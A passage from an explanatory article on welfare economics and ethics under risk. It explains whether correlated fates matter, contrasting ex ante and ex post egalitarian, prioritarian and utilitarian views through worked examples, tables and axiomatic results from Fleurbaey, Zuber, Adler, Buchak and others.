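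They also observe that the argument does not apply when people's outcomes are perfectly correlated. Suppose the second medicine would give both boys 1 or both boys 0.65. With full information, Teresa would choose it in the first case and reject it in the second, so without that information she can't infer what she would choose if she had it. She is then free to follow the boys' common interest in the higher expectation.

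This is an argument against neutrality. The gamble with shared fate is better than a certain 0.8 for each boy, because it is better for both and creates no inequality. A certain 0.8 for each is better than the gamble with split fates, by dominance. So the gamble is better when the boys share a fate than when their fates are split, although each boy's prospect is the same in both cases. The table compares an ex post rank-weighted view, which is consistent with this reasoning, with two neutral views. The prioritarian row uses g(u) = −1/u, which gives more priority to the worse off than the square root does.

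| Average value per boy, or rank-weighted value | 0.8 each for certain | Gamble, shared fate | Gamble, split fates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 0.8 | 0.825 | 0.825 |
| Ex post prioritarianism (g = −1/u) | −1.25 | −1.27 | −1.27 |
| Rank-weighted, ex post | 0.8 | 0.825 | 0.74 |

The prioritarian satisfies dominance and rejects the gamble with split fates, as Teresa does, but also rejects the gamble with shared fate and so remains neutral about correlation. Dominance and a concern for the worse off are therefore not enough to show that correlation matters. The argument also assumes that the planner respects people's expectations when everyone is in the same position. A utilitarian avoids this conclusion by rejecting an earlier step, the claim that 0.8 each is better than 1 and 0.65, because the latter has a slightly higher total.

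Fleurbaey keeps part of the Pareto principle. He applies it when there is no risk, so making everyone better off for certain counts as an improvement. He also applies it to equal risks, where everyone has the same well-being as everyone else in each state. He argues that the population is then like one person taking a risk, and that overriding everyone's expectations would be hard to justify. A stronger version also covers unequal people, as long as no one who is worse off than another person in one state is better off than that person in another. This version still doesn't cover Adam and Bill, because the coin determines which boy does better.

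Together with dominance, the conditions for no risk and equal risk lead to a rule that takes each outcome, finds the level that would be just as good if everyone had it, and then takes the expectation of these levels. Fleurbaey and Zuber start from similar conditions in *Fair management of social risk* (2016) but allow people to differ in their attitudes to risk. They read Harsanyi's theorem as evidence of a conflict between rationality, the ex ante Pareto principle and equity, whereas Harsanyi read it as a justification of utilitarianism.

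### Overriding what everyone wants

The obvious reply to Fleurbaey is that his planner overrides what everyone wants for themselves. If Teresa chose the medicine that gave each boy the better prospect, she could tell each of them that it was best for him given what she knew, and a guardian concerned only with that boy would agree. Choosing the other medicine would give both boys a worse prospect to prevent an inequality that neither guardian has reason to fear more than he values his boy's chance of perfect sight.

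Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve answer that an ideal guardian would know what was actually going to happen. Teresa could not justify giving Bill the second medicine by pointing to his guardian's approval if she knew it would leave him with the severe impairment and the guardian thought he had an even chance of avoiding it. The same is true if she did not know but could have found out without any trouble. They think approval based on ignorance is no better a justification when the ignorance is unavoidable.

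This last step is the doubtful one. In both comparison cases, Teresa has, or could easily get, information about Bill that his guardian lacks. In the original case she has no such information. She knows that one boy will do badly, but both guardians know that too, and it gives neither of them a reason to change his mind about what is best for the boy in his care. Teresa can foresee the pattern of outcomes, but whether that should affect her judgment depends on whether a pattern can be bad in a way that isn't reflected in anyone's prospects, and an argument about ignorance doesn't settle that.

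People's agreement can also be suspect because their beliefs differ, but Adam's and Bill's guardians agree about the probabilities. If two people bet against each other and each is confident of winning, both favour the bet, but at least one is misjudging the odds. Mongin and Pivato explain that such "spurious unanimity" helps produce the impossibility result that Harsanyi's premises can't all hold if two people differ in both their utilities and their probabilities. Fleurbaey acknowledges that his objection goes further, and that someone who believes the world is indeterministic might refuse to call risk ignorance. He replies that most practical risks involve ignorance of facts, and that knowing the final state would mean knowing more in any case.

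If Adam and Bill were adults, the reply could appeal to their autonomy. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve doubt that deferring to poorly informed preferences promotes autonomy. They add that autonomy covers only the choices a person has a right to make, and the medicines belong to Teresa. They accept that an agent whom both men had asked to pursue their expected interests might have good reason to choose the gamble. Whether the decision-maker is such an agent also matters in public health. In 2009, the US Preventive Services Task Force advised against routine mammograms for women in their forties because it judged that the expected harms to each woman modestly outweighed the benefits. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve agree that doctors acting as a woman's agent should not recommend something that is bad for her in expectation. But they think that public officials also have a duty to the women who will end up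 worst off, and may have reason to fund screening even if it makes everyone somewhat worse off in expectation.

They also allow for fairness. If having had an equal chance makes a bad result less unfair, a full description of the outcome must include that chance. Teresa then has to compare 0.8 for each person with 1 for one and 0.65 for the other after a fair lottery, and she might prefer the lottery without violating dominance.

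Another response questions what the Pareto principle means. Under split fates, Ann has an even chance of survival, but "whoever loses the toss" has none. *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* argues that the principle is incompletely defined and distinguishes two ways to complete it. If a policy had to be better under only one way of picking people out, the principle would amount to a version of utilitarianism. The paper prefers a reading on which a policy must be better however we pick people out. Teresa's gamble then does not qualify, because the boy who does worse gets 0.65 instead of 0.8. On this reading, the principle would not require neutrality between shared fate and split fates either, since whoever loses the toss has an even chance under shared fate and no chance under split fates.

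### What each view gives up

On the usual reading of the principle, every view except utilitarianism must reject at least one of Harsanyi's premises. The axioms of McCarthy and colleagues divide the views more finely.

| View | Harsanyi's premise rejected | McCarthy and colleagues' axiom rejected | Neutral about correlation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | None | None | Yes |
| Ex ante prioritarianism | Expected utility for society | Two-Stage Anonymity | Yes |
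| Ex post prioritarianism | Ex ante Pareto | Reduction to Prospects | Yes |
| Rank-weighted, ex post | Ex ante Pareto | Anteriority | No |

Ex ante prioritarians keep the Pareto principle but give up expected utility for society, because they rank split fates above Bob's certain death even though exactly one person survives either way. Some accept this drawback because, like Diamond, they think people are owed a fair chance.

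Ex post prioritarians and ex post rank-weighted egalitarians both reject the Pareto principle, but in different cases. Prioritarians violate it even when everyone is sure to end up equal, because they are more cautious than the people themselves. Egalitarians follow it in those cases but violate it when people might end up unequal. Only egalitarians have to reject Anteriority.

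## Why do some egalitarian views prefer that people share one fate?

An ex post egalitarian judges how equal each possible outcome would be before taking probabilities into account. If Ann's and Bob's fates are split, one of them lives and the other dies however the coin lands, so inequality is certain. If they share a fate, they are certain to end up equal, either both alive or both dead. Most egalitarians also care about total well-being, but its expected value is the same in the two cases, and so are Ann's and Bob's personal prospects. The ex post egalitarian therefore prefers the shared fate because it guarantees equality.

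An ex ante egalitarian doesn't prefer that people share one fate, because Ann and Bob have equal chances whether or not they do. Adler and Sanchirico (2006), in *Inequality and Uncertainty*, describe the choice between the ex ante and ex post approaches as one between "the equality of prospects" and "the prospects for equality".

### Three egalitarian functions

The earlier rank-weighted rule put ¾ of the weight on the worse off of two people. A milder version uses weights of ⅔ and ⅓, which gives the average of the two levels minus a sixth of the gap between them. Maximin puts all the weight on the worst off, so the value of an outcome is its lowest level.

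The equally distributed equivalent of an outcome is the level of well-being that would be just as good if everyone had it. In the form that Fleurbaey gives as the classic example, it is calculated by applying a concave function g to each person's well-being, averaging the results, and then applying the inverse of g. If g is the square root, levels of 9 and 1 have roots of 3 and 1, which average 2, so the equivalent is 2 squared, or 4. The ordinary average is 5, so a planner using this measure would give up as much as one unit of average well-being to eliminate the inequality.

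The table shows each function's ordinary expected value across heads and tails in the coin example. As before, f(k) is the value of an outcome with k survivors.

| Function | f(0), f(1), f(2) | Shared fate | Split fates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank weights of ⅔ and ⅓ | 0, ⅓, 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Maximin | 0, 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Equally distributed equivalent (square root) | 0, ¼, 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

In every row the second survivor adds more than the first, so f is convex and, by the earlier test, the planner favours shared fates. Under rank weights, a lone survivor is the better off of the two, so their life gets the smaller weight. Under maximin, a lone survivor doesn't raise the lowest level.

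The third function is closely related to ex post prioritarianism, which is neutral to correlation. Both use a sum of square roots to which each survivor adds the same amount, but the third function then squares the result. The two functions rank riskless outcomes identically, and they differ on correlation only because of the squaring. The same is true for any strictly concave g, because its inverse is convex.

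When k of n people survive, the square-root version gives f(k) = (k/n)². A standard rank-weighted function based on the Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality, gives the same value. Its weights are 1 for the best off, 3 for the next, then 5, and so on, all divided by n². The survivors occupy the top k ranks, and the first k odd numbers add up to k², so their weights sum to k²/n².

For the earlier group of ten people at 10% risk, the value is 0.81 if a lottery picks exactly one to die, 0.819 if their risks are independent and 0.9 if they all share one fate. The expected value of k² is the square of k's average plus its variance, so when the expected death toll is fixed, this planner prefers the pattern with the most variable toll. Maximin gives 0, 0.349 and 0.9 in the same three cases, which are the chances that nobody dies.

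### Weighting expectations instead

If the planner applies the weights of ⅔ and ⅓ to expected well-being, both policies are worth ½ and the preference for shared fate disappears, as it did with the earlier weights of ¾ and ¼.

Adler and Sanchirico show when a rank-weighted function gives different values ex ante, where expectations are taken first, and ex post, where they are taken last. The two values are equal if everyone keeps the same rank in every state. If the levels in the outcome are known in advance and only their assignment to people is uncertain, the ex ante value is higher, because taking expectations first averages away inequality that is bound to occur. Split fates are the simplest case.

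Ben Porath, Gilboa and Schmeidler, who devised the three coin policies, proposed a hybrid of the kind described earlier in 1997. With equal weight on the ex ante and ex post values, the results are:

| Policy | Ex ante | Ex post | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared fate | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Split fates | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Bob certain to die | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Only the average distinguishes all three policies. It ranks split fates above Bob's certain death because the chances are equal, and shared fate above split fates because the results are equal.

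Fleurbaey objects that a mixture of this kind combines the drawbacks of its parts, and small changes to the numbers support his objection. A mixed planner would choose a certain 0.45 for each person over split fates, although split fates give both people a higher expectation, ½. The same planner would choose split fates over Bob's certain death even if the survivor under split fates got only 0.9 instead of 1. The mixed value would be 0.375 for split fates and 0.33 for Bob's certain death, yet split fates would lead to a worse outcome whichever way the coin landed. A defender can reply that anyone who cares about both chances and results should expect to make such trades.

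### The case for judging outcomes first

Adler and Sanchirico think the planner should not mix the ex ante and ex post approaches. In their main example, one policy raises Janet's and John's well-being by 400 each, and another raises the well-being of just one of them, chosen at random, by 900. The gamble gives each an expected gain of 450, so an ex ante egalitarian chooses it. An ex post egalitarian who gives a weight of ⅔ to the worse-off person and ⅓ to the better-off person values the gamble at 300 and chooses the certain 400.

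One argument for the ex post approach rests on the sure-thing principle, which says that if two policies lead to equally good outcomes in some state of the world, the choice between them should depend only on the other states. An ex ante egalitarian can violate this principle. Suppose there are two equally likely states. Person A has 10 in the first and 200 in the second, while person B has 20 in the first and 100 in the second. A policy would transfer 10 from A to B in the first state only, where A is already poorer, leaving A with 0 and B with 30. But it would also change their expectations from 105 and 60 to 100 and 65, so an ex ante egalitarian approves. If A's and B's levels in the second state were swapped, she would disapprove, although the policy does nothing in that state.

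Diamond would reply that society should care about giving people a fair chance. Adler and Sanchirico answer with the philosopher John Broome's argument that equal expectations are not the same as fair treatment. If a fair coin toss has already awarded a prize to Ann over Bob, tossing again would make their expectations equal again, but it would be no fairer than accepting the first result.

They add that an ex ante planner may keep wanting to toss again. In their example, a prize of 100 units shrinks by one with each further toss, and the planner values a policy at the total minus half the gap between people's expectations. Once a toss has produced a winner, stopping with 50 units left is worth 25. One more toss would leave 49 units and equal expectations, which is worth 49. She keeps tossing until only two units remain. Fleurbaey notes a reply from the economists Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal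 that makes this argument less conclusive. They let the chances people had in the past count, so one toss is enough, but the planner can then no longer rank policies by people's current prospects alone.

Janet and John both prefer the gamble, but Adler and Sanchirico argue that their agreement gives a planner who considers equality no reason to change her mind, because each is thinking only of their own well-being. If the gamble gave 900 either to both of them or to neither, the ex post value would rise to 450 and she would take it too.

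None of this is enough to justify a preference for shared fates, since ex post prioritarians satisfy the sure-thing principle too. The preference requires the further claim that the value of one person's well-being depends on how others fare.

### Rank weights from behind a veil of ignorance

*Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Buchak 2017) argues for rank weights, and so for that further claim, by asking what people would choose if they did not know who they would be. Harsanyi thought they would assume an equal chance of being each person and maximise expected utility, which leads to utilitarianism. The philosopher John Rawls thought they could not assign probabilities and would choose by maximin. Buchak keeps Harsanyi's equal chances but replaces expected utility maximisation with a different theory of rational choice.

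On her theory, a person can reasonably give less weight to benefits that arrive only if things go well. Suppose a job at a start-up has a 20% chance of leading to a life worth 1, a 50% chance of 4, a 29% chance of 6 and a 1% chance of 7. The worker is sure of at least 1, with an 80% chance of gaining 3 more, a 30% chance of another 2 and a 1% chance of another 1. Multiplying each gain by its probability and adding the results gives the ordinary expectation, 4.01. A cautious person might square the probabilities first, which reduces the value to 3.10 and makes a safe job worth 4 the better choice.

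Behind the veil, the chance of getting at least a given level is the share of the population at or above that level. If 20% of people have 1, 50% have 4, 29% have 6 and 1% have 7, the cautious chooser again prefers 4 for everyone. The utilitarian narrowly prefers the unequal distribution, because its average is 4.01.

Buchak argues that the chooser should be cautious by considering decisions we make for other people. Suppose an acquaintance has hurt his shoulder, and you can't tell whether he has a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful, while ice would help a little or do nothing. If you don't know his attitude to risk, you should use ice, even if you would risk heat on your own shoulder. She concludes that we should assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable, and that choices behind the veil should reflect it.

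*Relative priority* (Buchak 2022) denies that this makes inequality bad in itself. It holds that people who are relatively badly off have stronger claims, and that the weights express the strength of those claims. *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance* (Weithman 2025) rejects both the equal chances and the rule about caution.

Buchak's argument covers only distributions that are certain. In *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, Nebel (2020) considers three ways to extend it to risk, with a weight of ¾ on the worse-off person or worse state and ¼ on the better. The ex post version values each outcome, then combines the outcomes cautiously. The ex ante version values each person's prospect cautiously, then combines these values across people. The veiled version evaluates the prospect of one chooser who is equally likely to be Cat in state 1, Dan in state 1, Cat in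 state 2 or Dan in state 2, and weights these four results 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16 from best to worst.

| Prospect | State 1 (Cat, Dan) | State 2 (Cat, Dan) | Value of each outcome | Value to Cat, to Dan | Ex post | Ex ante | Veiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 32, 32 | 56, 24 | 32, 32 | 38, 26 | 32 | 29 | 30 |
| D | 32, 28 | 60, 32 | 29, 39 | 39, 29 | 31.5 | 31.5 | 32 |
| E | 24, 32 | 56, 32 | 26, 38 | 32, 32 | 29 | 32 | 30 |
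| F | 52, 24 | 24, 52 | 31, 31 | 31, 31 | 31 | 31 | 31 |

The ex post version ranks C above D, although D is better for both people. The ex ante version ranks E above D, although D has the better outcome in each state. The veiled version makes both kinds of mistake. It ranks F above C, although C has the better outcome in each state, and F above E, although E is better for both people. Nebel argues that Buchak's reasoning leads to the veiled version, because someone who does not know who they are has no reason to separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

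All three of Nebel's versions give ¼ to both shared fate and split fates. The veiled version does so because it is the neutral rule described earlier, which values every policy as a single average prospect. In the ex post version, the planner's aversion to inequality between people lowers the value of split fates, but her aversion to risk across states lowers the value of shared fate by the same amount. So the egalitarian functions in the first table favour shared fate only because we took an ordinary expectation across states.

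Nebel also observes that someone who thinks inequality is bad even when it is bad for nobody can more easily defend going against everyone's interests. Buchak rejects that view of inequality, but it gives a more direct reason than hers for preferring shared fates.

### More than two people

For larger groups and more levels of well-being, supermodularity is the property that corresponds to a convex f. A function is supermodular if raising two people's levels together always adds at least as much value as the sum of the gains from raising each person's level alone. For example, if Ann and Bob both have 1, raising one of them to 4 increases the square-root equivalent from 1 to 2.25, a gain of 1.25. Raising both to 4 increases it to 4, a gain of 3, which is more than twice 1.25. Maximin and rank weights that favour the worse off are also supermodular. With such functions, the value of helping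 someone can depend on everyone else's level, including the levels of people the policy does not affect.

The small shifts of probability described earlier make two people more likely to do well or badly together. Meyer and Strulovici prove that a series of such shifts leads from one pattern of risk to another if and only if every supermodular function ranks the second pattern at least as high as the first.

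Disagreement is possible even with two people if there are three levels. One of Meyer and Strulovici's examples has this structure, with death, injury and health as the levels here. Each pattern has four equally likely outcomes:

| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 | Outcome 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pattern | Ann dies, Bob injured | Ann injured, Bob dies | Both injured | Both healthy |
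| Second pattern | Both die | Both injured | Ann injured, Bob healthy | Ann healthy, Bob injured |

Suppose Ann and Bob each have a ¼ chance of death, a ½ chance of injury and a ¼ chance of full health. Under the first pattern of risk, if either is healthy then both are, but they never both die. Under the second, if either dies then both do, but they are never both healthy. Which pattern counts as sharing one fate therefore depends on whether we look at health or at deaths. A maximin planner, who maximises the expected welfare of whoever ends up worse off, chooses between them according to how bad the injury is. If death is worth 0, full health 1 and life with the injury 0.8, she prefers the second pattern, by 0.6 to 0.45. If life with the injury is worth only 0.2, she prefers the first, by 0.3 to 0.15.

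With three people, egalitarians can disagree even when the only possible outcomes are life and death. In the earlier example with Ann, Bob and Cara, the planner who preferred the two-coin arrangement cared only whether everybody survived, which is maximin. The planner who preferred three independent coins counted only survivors beyond the first, which gives equal weight to the two worst off and none to the best off. The square-root equivalent averages ⅓ under both arrangements, so it favors neither.

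It is therefore unclear what "more correlated" should mean for a group. Meyer and Strulovici compare five definitions. One, called concordance, requires that for any set of individual thresholds, people are more likely to all end up above their thresholds and also more likely to all end up below them. Another, dispersion, requires the number of people above their thresholds to be more spread out. All five definitions agree for two people, but for four or more, no two are equivalent.

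### Equality among the dead

The main objection to preferring shared fate is that half of the equality it brings comes from the death of someone who would otherwise have survived. Under split fates, Bob lives if the coin lands tails. Under shared fate, he dies with Ann, and they are equal in that state only because he dies. With weights of ⅔ and ⅓, split fates lose a sixth for inequality on heads and another sixth on tails. Shared fate avoids the loss on heads because Bob lives, and the loss on tails because he dies. According to the objection, if equality is worth having, its value can't come from anything good about the death of a person whose survival would have harmed nobody.

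Egalitarians usually answer that equality is one value among several. Buchak explains that they typically also hold that it is better if people are better off. Adler and Sanchirico's planner likewise would not be satisfied with a world where everyone was "equally wretched". If Ann is already dead, Bob's death lowers the value of the outcome from ⅓ to 0 with these rank weights, and from ¼ to 0 with the square-root equivalent. Only a maximin planner is indifferent to Bob's death in that case. The others prefer shared fate because they value saving Bob more when Ann lives than when she dies.

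This answers the charge that egalitarians would welcome Bob's death, but it does not remove the preference. When personal risks are equal, the expected total is equal too, so even a slight concern for equality decides the choice. Egalitarians will also accept more expected deaths. In the lifeboat example from Gajdos and colleagues, the skipper can draw lots and save two of the four passengers for certain, or let everyone aboard and risk losing them all. A planner who uses the square-root equivalent values two survivors at ¼, so she lets everyone aboard if the boat has more than a 25% chance of staying afloat. At 30%, the expected number of survivors falls from 2 to 1.2, and each passenger's chance of survival falls from 50% to 30%, so every passenger would rather draw lots. A maximin planner would let everyone aboard if the boat had any chance of staying afloat.

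A milder egalitarian would require better odds. If g(u) is u to the power 0.9 instead of the square root of u, the boat needs a 46% chance of staying afloat. The threshold stays below 50% as long as g has any curvature, so this kind of egalitarian will always accept some extra risk to everyone so that they share one fate.

### Raw milk and eggs

Bovens (2014), in *Evaluating risky prospects*, uses food safety to test our intuitions. Three people eat a raw food. There are three equally likely states, and a person's well-being is 1 if they stay healthy and 0 if they die. With one food, contamination kills all three in one state and nobody in the other two. With another, it kills one person in every state, a different one each time. Regulation would prevent all the deaths, but its costs would leave everyone with a well-being of ⅔. Average expected well-being is ⅔ in every case, so a utilitarian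 is indifferent between the three options.

Bovens applies the square-root function within each state to measure aversion to inequality between people, and across states to measure aversion to the chance that the whole group does badly. The last column shows the result of doing both.

| Policy | Inequality within states | Spread across states | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three die together | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
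| One dies in every state | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Regulation | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

If the government can regulate only one food, an analyst concerned about inequality will regulate the one that always kills one person, and an analyst concerned about catastrophe will regulate the one that may kill everybody. An analyst equally concerned about both is indifferent, for the same reason that the two kinds of caution cancelled out in Nebel's ex post version.

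Bovens thinks the right answer depends on what the worst outcome is. The chance of losing everyone may seem more important if the worst outcome is death, while inequality may seem more important if people who fall ill lose all their money to medical bills. The egalitarian functions all give the same result in both cases because the numbers are the same.

The case of medical bills supports egalitarians better, but it also makes the assumption of fixed well-being hardest to maintain. Someone who has lost everything still has to live among people who have not, and may have less power or standing. The well-being numbers should already include those effects, but it is difficult to set them aside when imagining the case. Fleurbaey similarly thinks the opposite intuition, that we should avoid catastrophe, may appeal to us only because we worry that losing one generation would endanger the next.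 Bovens proposes setting the strength of each concern separately for each area of policy, which accommodates both intuitions but gives up on a single function for every kind of risk.

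## Can a view respond to correlation and still disregard people who are unaffected?

It seems that a choice should not depend on people whose well-being it doesn't affect. Economists call this principle separability. Adler, Bossert and colleagues (2025), in *Ex post approaches to prioritarianism and sufficientarianism*, defend it with the example of Cleopatra. If archaeologists proved that illness had made her life miserable, the discovery should not influence public policy today. An earlier version, published as a University of Tokyo discussion paper (Adler, Bossert and colleagues 2023), also gives the example of colonists who leave Earth and lose all contact with it. Their later decisions should not depend on the people who stayed behind. Fleurbaey, Gajdos and Zuber (2015), in *Social rationality, separability, and equity under uncertainty*, add that planners rarely know how well people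 fared in the distant past, and that perhaps only those a decision affects should have a say in it.

Egalitarian views easily violate the principle. *Inequality aversion and separability in social risk evaluation* (Fleurbaey and Zuber 2013) gives a case in which Robinson wants to climb a tree while Friday is on the other side of the island. Suppose Robinson's well-being is 5 if he stays on the ground. If he climbs, he is equally likely to fall and end up at 3 or to avoid falling and end up at 9. The table shows the expected value of the lowest well-being level, which a maximin planner uses to compare the options.

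| Friday's level | Robinson stays | Robinson climbs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 6 |
| 6 | 5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |

The planner approves of the climb if Friday has 10 and disapproves if he has 6. If Friday has 2, he is the worst off whatever happens, and a planner who breaks ties by the next-lowest level also approves. Friday's level changes the verdict only when a fall would change who is worse off. Fleurbaey and Zuber note that some rank-weighted functions are separable if each generation is sure to be better off than the one before, because nobody's rank can then change.

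### The mirror-image argument

No view that is sensitive to correlation can satisfy separability in full. Fleurbaey and Zuber show this with four policies, each of which gives two people an even chance of 1 or 0. With Ann, Bob and a fair coin, they are:

| Policy | Ann lives on | Bob lives on | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Tails | Tails | Shared fate |
| B | Heads | Tails | Split fates |
| C | Tails | Heads | Split fates |
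| D | Heads | Heads | Shared fate |

An ex post egalitarian prefers A to B because A guarantees equality. Bob lives on tails under both policies, so the choice does not affect him in any state. Full separability therefore requires the ranking to stay the same if we give him any other prospect that is identical under both. If he lives on heads instead, A becomes C and B becomes D. The egalitarian must then prefer C to D, even though D guarantees equality and C guarantees inequality.

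The argument works equally well against someone who dislikes shared fates. Because the coin is fair, A and D give the same chances of the same outcomes, and so do B and C. A planner who cares only about those chances has to be indifferent between all four. Adler, Bossert and colleagues prove more generally that if a planner maximises the expected value of outcomes and accepts full separability, swapping one person's levels between two equally likely states never matters.

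A view can depend on bystanders even if it is insensitive to correlation. For example, a planner who applies rank weights to expected well-being ignores correlation, but the weight she gives to Robinson's expected gain depends on whether Friday's expected well-being is higher than his.

### What full separability leaves

Adler, Bossert and colleagues call the full principle "prospect independence of the unconcerned", where the unconcerned are people whose well-being in every state is the same under both options. They use it in what they believe is the first axiomatic characterisation of ex post prioritarianism. For three or more people, a ranking is ex post prioritarian if and only if it satisfies this principle and four others. The other four require that the planner maximises the expected value of outcomes and that small changes in a policy do not cause jumps in the ranking. They also require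 that a guaranteed gain for some people counts as an improvement if no one else is made worse off, and that a guaranteed transfer from a better-off person to a worse-off one counts as an improvement if it does not reverse their positions.

The proof first uses separability between riskless outcomes to show that the planner ranks them by a sum, Σᵢ g(uᵢ). This ranking still allows her to maximise the expectation of the sum's square or of its square root. Full separability under risk rules out both and leaves only the expectation of the sum itself. The transfer principle then makes g concave.

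Adler, Bossert and colleagues also show what an egalitarian has to give up to keep full separability. Suppose Ann, Bob and Cara all live if a fair coin lands heads and die if it lands tails. An egalitarian who respects people's expectations when everyone is in the same position thinks it would be worse to move Ann's survival to tails. By full separability, this move is then worse whatever happens to Bob and Cara. The same reasoning applies to moving Bob's survival and then Cara's. Each move makes things worse, but after all three, everyone lives on tails and dies on heads, which is as good as the original policy. Utilitarians avoid this contradiction because they don't think equality makes the original policy better. Ex post prioritarians avoid it because they override people's expectations even when everyone shares the same fate. Fleurbaey values equality and respects people's expectations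 when everyone shares the same fate, but gives up full separability.

### Disregarding people who bear no risk

As a compromise, Fleurbaey and Zuber use a weaker axiom, "independence of the utilities of the sure", which requires the planner to disregard the level of anyone who is unaffected and bears no risk. Changing a level that is the same in every state can't alter its correlation with anything. The axiom covers Friday, whose level is certain, but not Bob in the mirror-image argument, because he might die.

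They combine this axiom with Fleurbaey's conditions (dominance, and respect for people's interests when there is no risk or everyone shares the same risk), together with impartiality and continuity. Their Proposition 1 shows that only two kinds of function satisfy all of these. One is utilitarianism. The other ranks policies by a product:

(1/α) Σₛ πₛ Πᵢ (αuᵢ(s) + β)^(1/n)

Here n is the number of people, α is not zero, and αu + β must be positive at every possible level of well-being.

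The island example shows where the product comes from. Changing Friday's certain level must not change how the planner ranks Robinson's gambles. Two functions give the same expected-value ranking of all gambles only if one equals the other multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. So a change in Friday's level can only shift the values of all Robinson's outcomes by the same amount or scale them by the same factor. The planner's function is a sum if the change only shifts these values, and a product if it scales them.

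With α = 1 and β = 0, the value of an outcome is the geometric mean, which for two people is the square root of the product of their levels. If Friday has 10, staying on the ground is worth 7.07 and climbing is worth 7.48. If he has 6, the values are 5.48 and 5.80, and if he has 2, they are 3.16 and 3.35. Climbing is about 5.8% better in each case. But the planner still cares about correlation. If Ann and Bob each have an even chance of 9 or 1, the prospect is worth 5 when they are certain to get the same level and 3 when they are certain to get different levels.

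Friday can even face a risk of his own, as long as it is independent of Robinson's. Friday's risk then multiplies the value of both options by the same factor. A planner who uses a product therefore needs to know about bystanders only if their outcomes are correlated with those of the people affected. In a related result, *Multidimensional Risk Made Easy* (2026) finds that planners whose rankings ignore independent background risk evaluate weighted totals of well-being with exponential functions, which turn sums into products, or with mixtures of such functions.

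### People on the shore

In life-and-death cases, the weaker axiom restricts f(k), the value of an outcome with k survivors. Adding one certain survivor to both options turns f(k) into f(k+1), and this must not change how the options are ranked. This requires each extra survivor to add b times as much value as the one before, for some fixed b. If b is 1, f is a straight line. The planner favours shared fates if b is more than 1 and disfavours them if b is less than 1.

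The square-root equivalent from the egalitarian views fails this test. Its f is proportional to k², so successive survivors add 1, 3, 5 and 7, and the ratio between them keeps changing. In the earlier lifeboat case, a planner who used this function and counted only the four passengers let them all aboard, instead of saving two for certain, if the boat had more than a 25% chance of staying afloat. Adding 96 people who are safe on shore raises the threshold to 49.5%, close to the utilitarian's 50%. A planner who uses this function therefore has to decide whose lives to count before she can advise the skipper.

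The product avoids only part of this problem. Suppose α = 8 and β = 1, so that f(k) is proportional to 9^(k/n). The threshold is again 25% with four people, but it is 48.9% with a hundred. It doesn't depend on how well off the people on the shore are, but it still depends on how many there are, because n appears in the exponent. Fleurbaey and Zuber acknowledge this, and consider replacing n with a fixed number, q, so that the existence of unaffected people who bear no risk makes no difference either.

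A serious drawback is that the planner then respects the shared expectations of a group at risk only if it has exactly q members. Suppose q is 1, α and β are both 1, and there are ten people. Each survivor then doubles the value of the outcome. The planner would rather take a 1% chance that all ten live, with everyone dying otherwise, than save three people for certain, chosen by lot. The gamble has an expected value of 11.23, compared with 8 for saving three, so she prefers it even though it cuts each person's chance of survival from 30% to 1%. If she must respect the shared expectations of groups of every size, only utilitarianism is left.

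### A limit on inequality aversion

The product also limits how much a planner can care about inequality. Fleurbaey and Zuber add a transfer principle like the one above, which requires α to be positive. If well-being can be any positive number, the most inequality-averse function left is the geometric mean. It treats levels of 9 and 1 as equivalent to 3 each, so the planner would accept a drop in average well-being from 5 to 3 to remove the inequality. The function −1/u, from the case of Adam and Bill, would make them equivalent to 1.8 each, but the axioms rule it out.

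Greater aversion is possible if β is negative, but the formula then works only when everyone's well-being lies in a narrow range. Economists often measure inequality aversion on a scale where the square root has degree ½, the logarithm has degree 1 and −1/u has degree 2. Aversion can exceed degree 2 only if the highest possible level of well-being is less than twice the lowest, and it can exceed degree 11 only if the highest is less than 1.1 times the lowest. A scale on which death is 0 and life is 1 doesn't meet these conditions. Fleurbaey and Zuber say that whether an evaluator may rescale well-being to fit is a delicate question, which depends on what the numbers are supposed to measure.

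### Products that disfavour shared fates

Bommier and Zuber had already derived a product rule for successive generations in 2008. Fleurbaey and Zuber explain that it rests on a different form of the Pareto principle, which applies when people's risks are independent. The rule allows a planner to be averse to catastrophe.

One such rule gives an outcome the value 1 − Πᵢ(1 − cuᵢ), where c is positive and small enough to keep every factor above zero. If c is ½, then zero, one and two survivors are worth 0, ½ and ¾. A shared fate for Ann and Bob is worth 0.375, and split fates are worth 0.5. If Cara is certain to live, the difference between the two policies halves, but their ranking doesn't change. So a planner can disregard people who are unaffected and bear no risk, whether she prefers shared or split fates.

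When nothing is at risk, this rule favours well-being levels of 1.5 and 0.5, which it values at 0.81, over levels of 1 and 1, which it values at 0.75. The rule therefore violates the transfer principle. A planner can avoid this preference for inequality by first applying a concave function to each person's well-being. For example, she could use −exp(−Σᵢ√uᵢ), a function of the exponential kind that Fleurbaey and colleagues also study. But she would then be more cautious about risks to Ann than Ann's expected well-being warrants, even if Ann were the only person at risk.

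Bommier and Zuber applied their rules to the risk of human extinction. A planner who adds up well-being discounts the future only because later generations might not exist. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) finds that, if the population is constant and the chance of extinction in each period is M, the long-run discount factor is 1 − M, so a benefit one period later counts for 1 − M times as much.

Catastrophe aversion changes this, as a simple case shows. Suppose every generation that exists has the same well-being, u, and generations that never exist count as zero. Let r = 1 − cu, which is less than 1. If history contains N generations, a small benefit to any one of them is worth c·r^(N−1). But a benefit t generations from now counts only if history lasts that long. Averaging over the possible values of N gives the benefit a weight proportional to [(1 − M)r]^t, so the discount factor is (1 −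 M)r.

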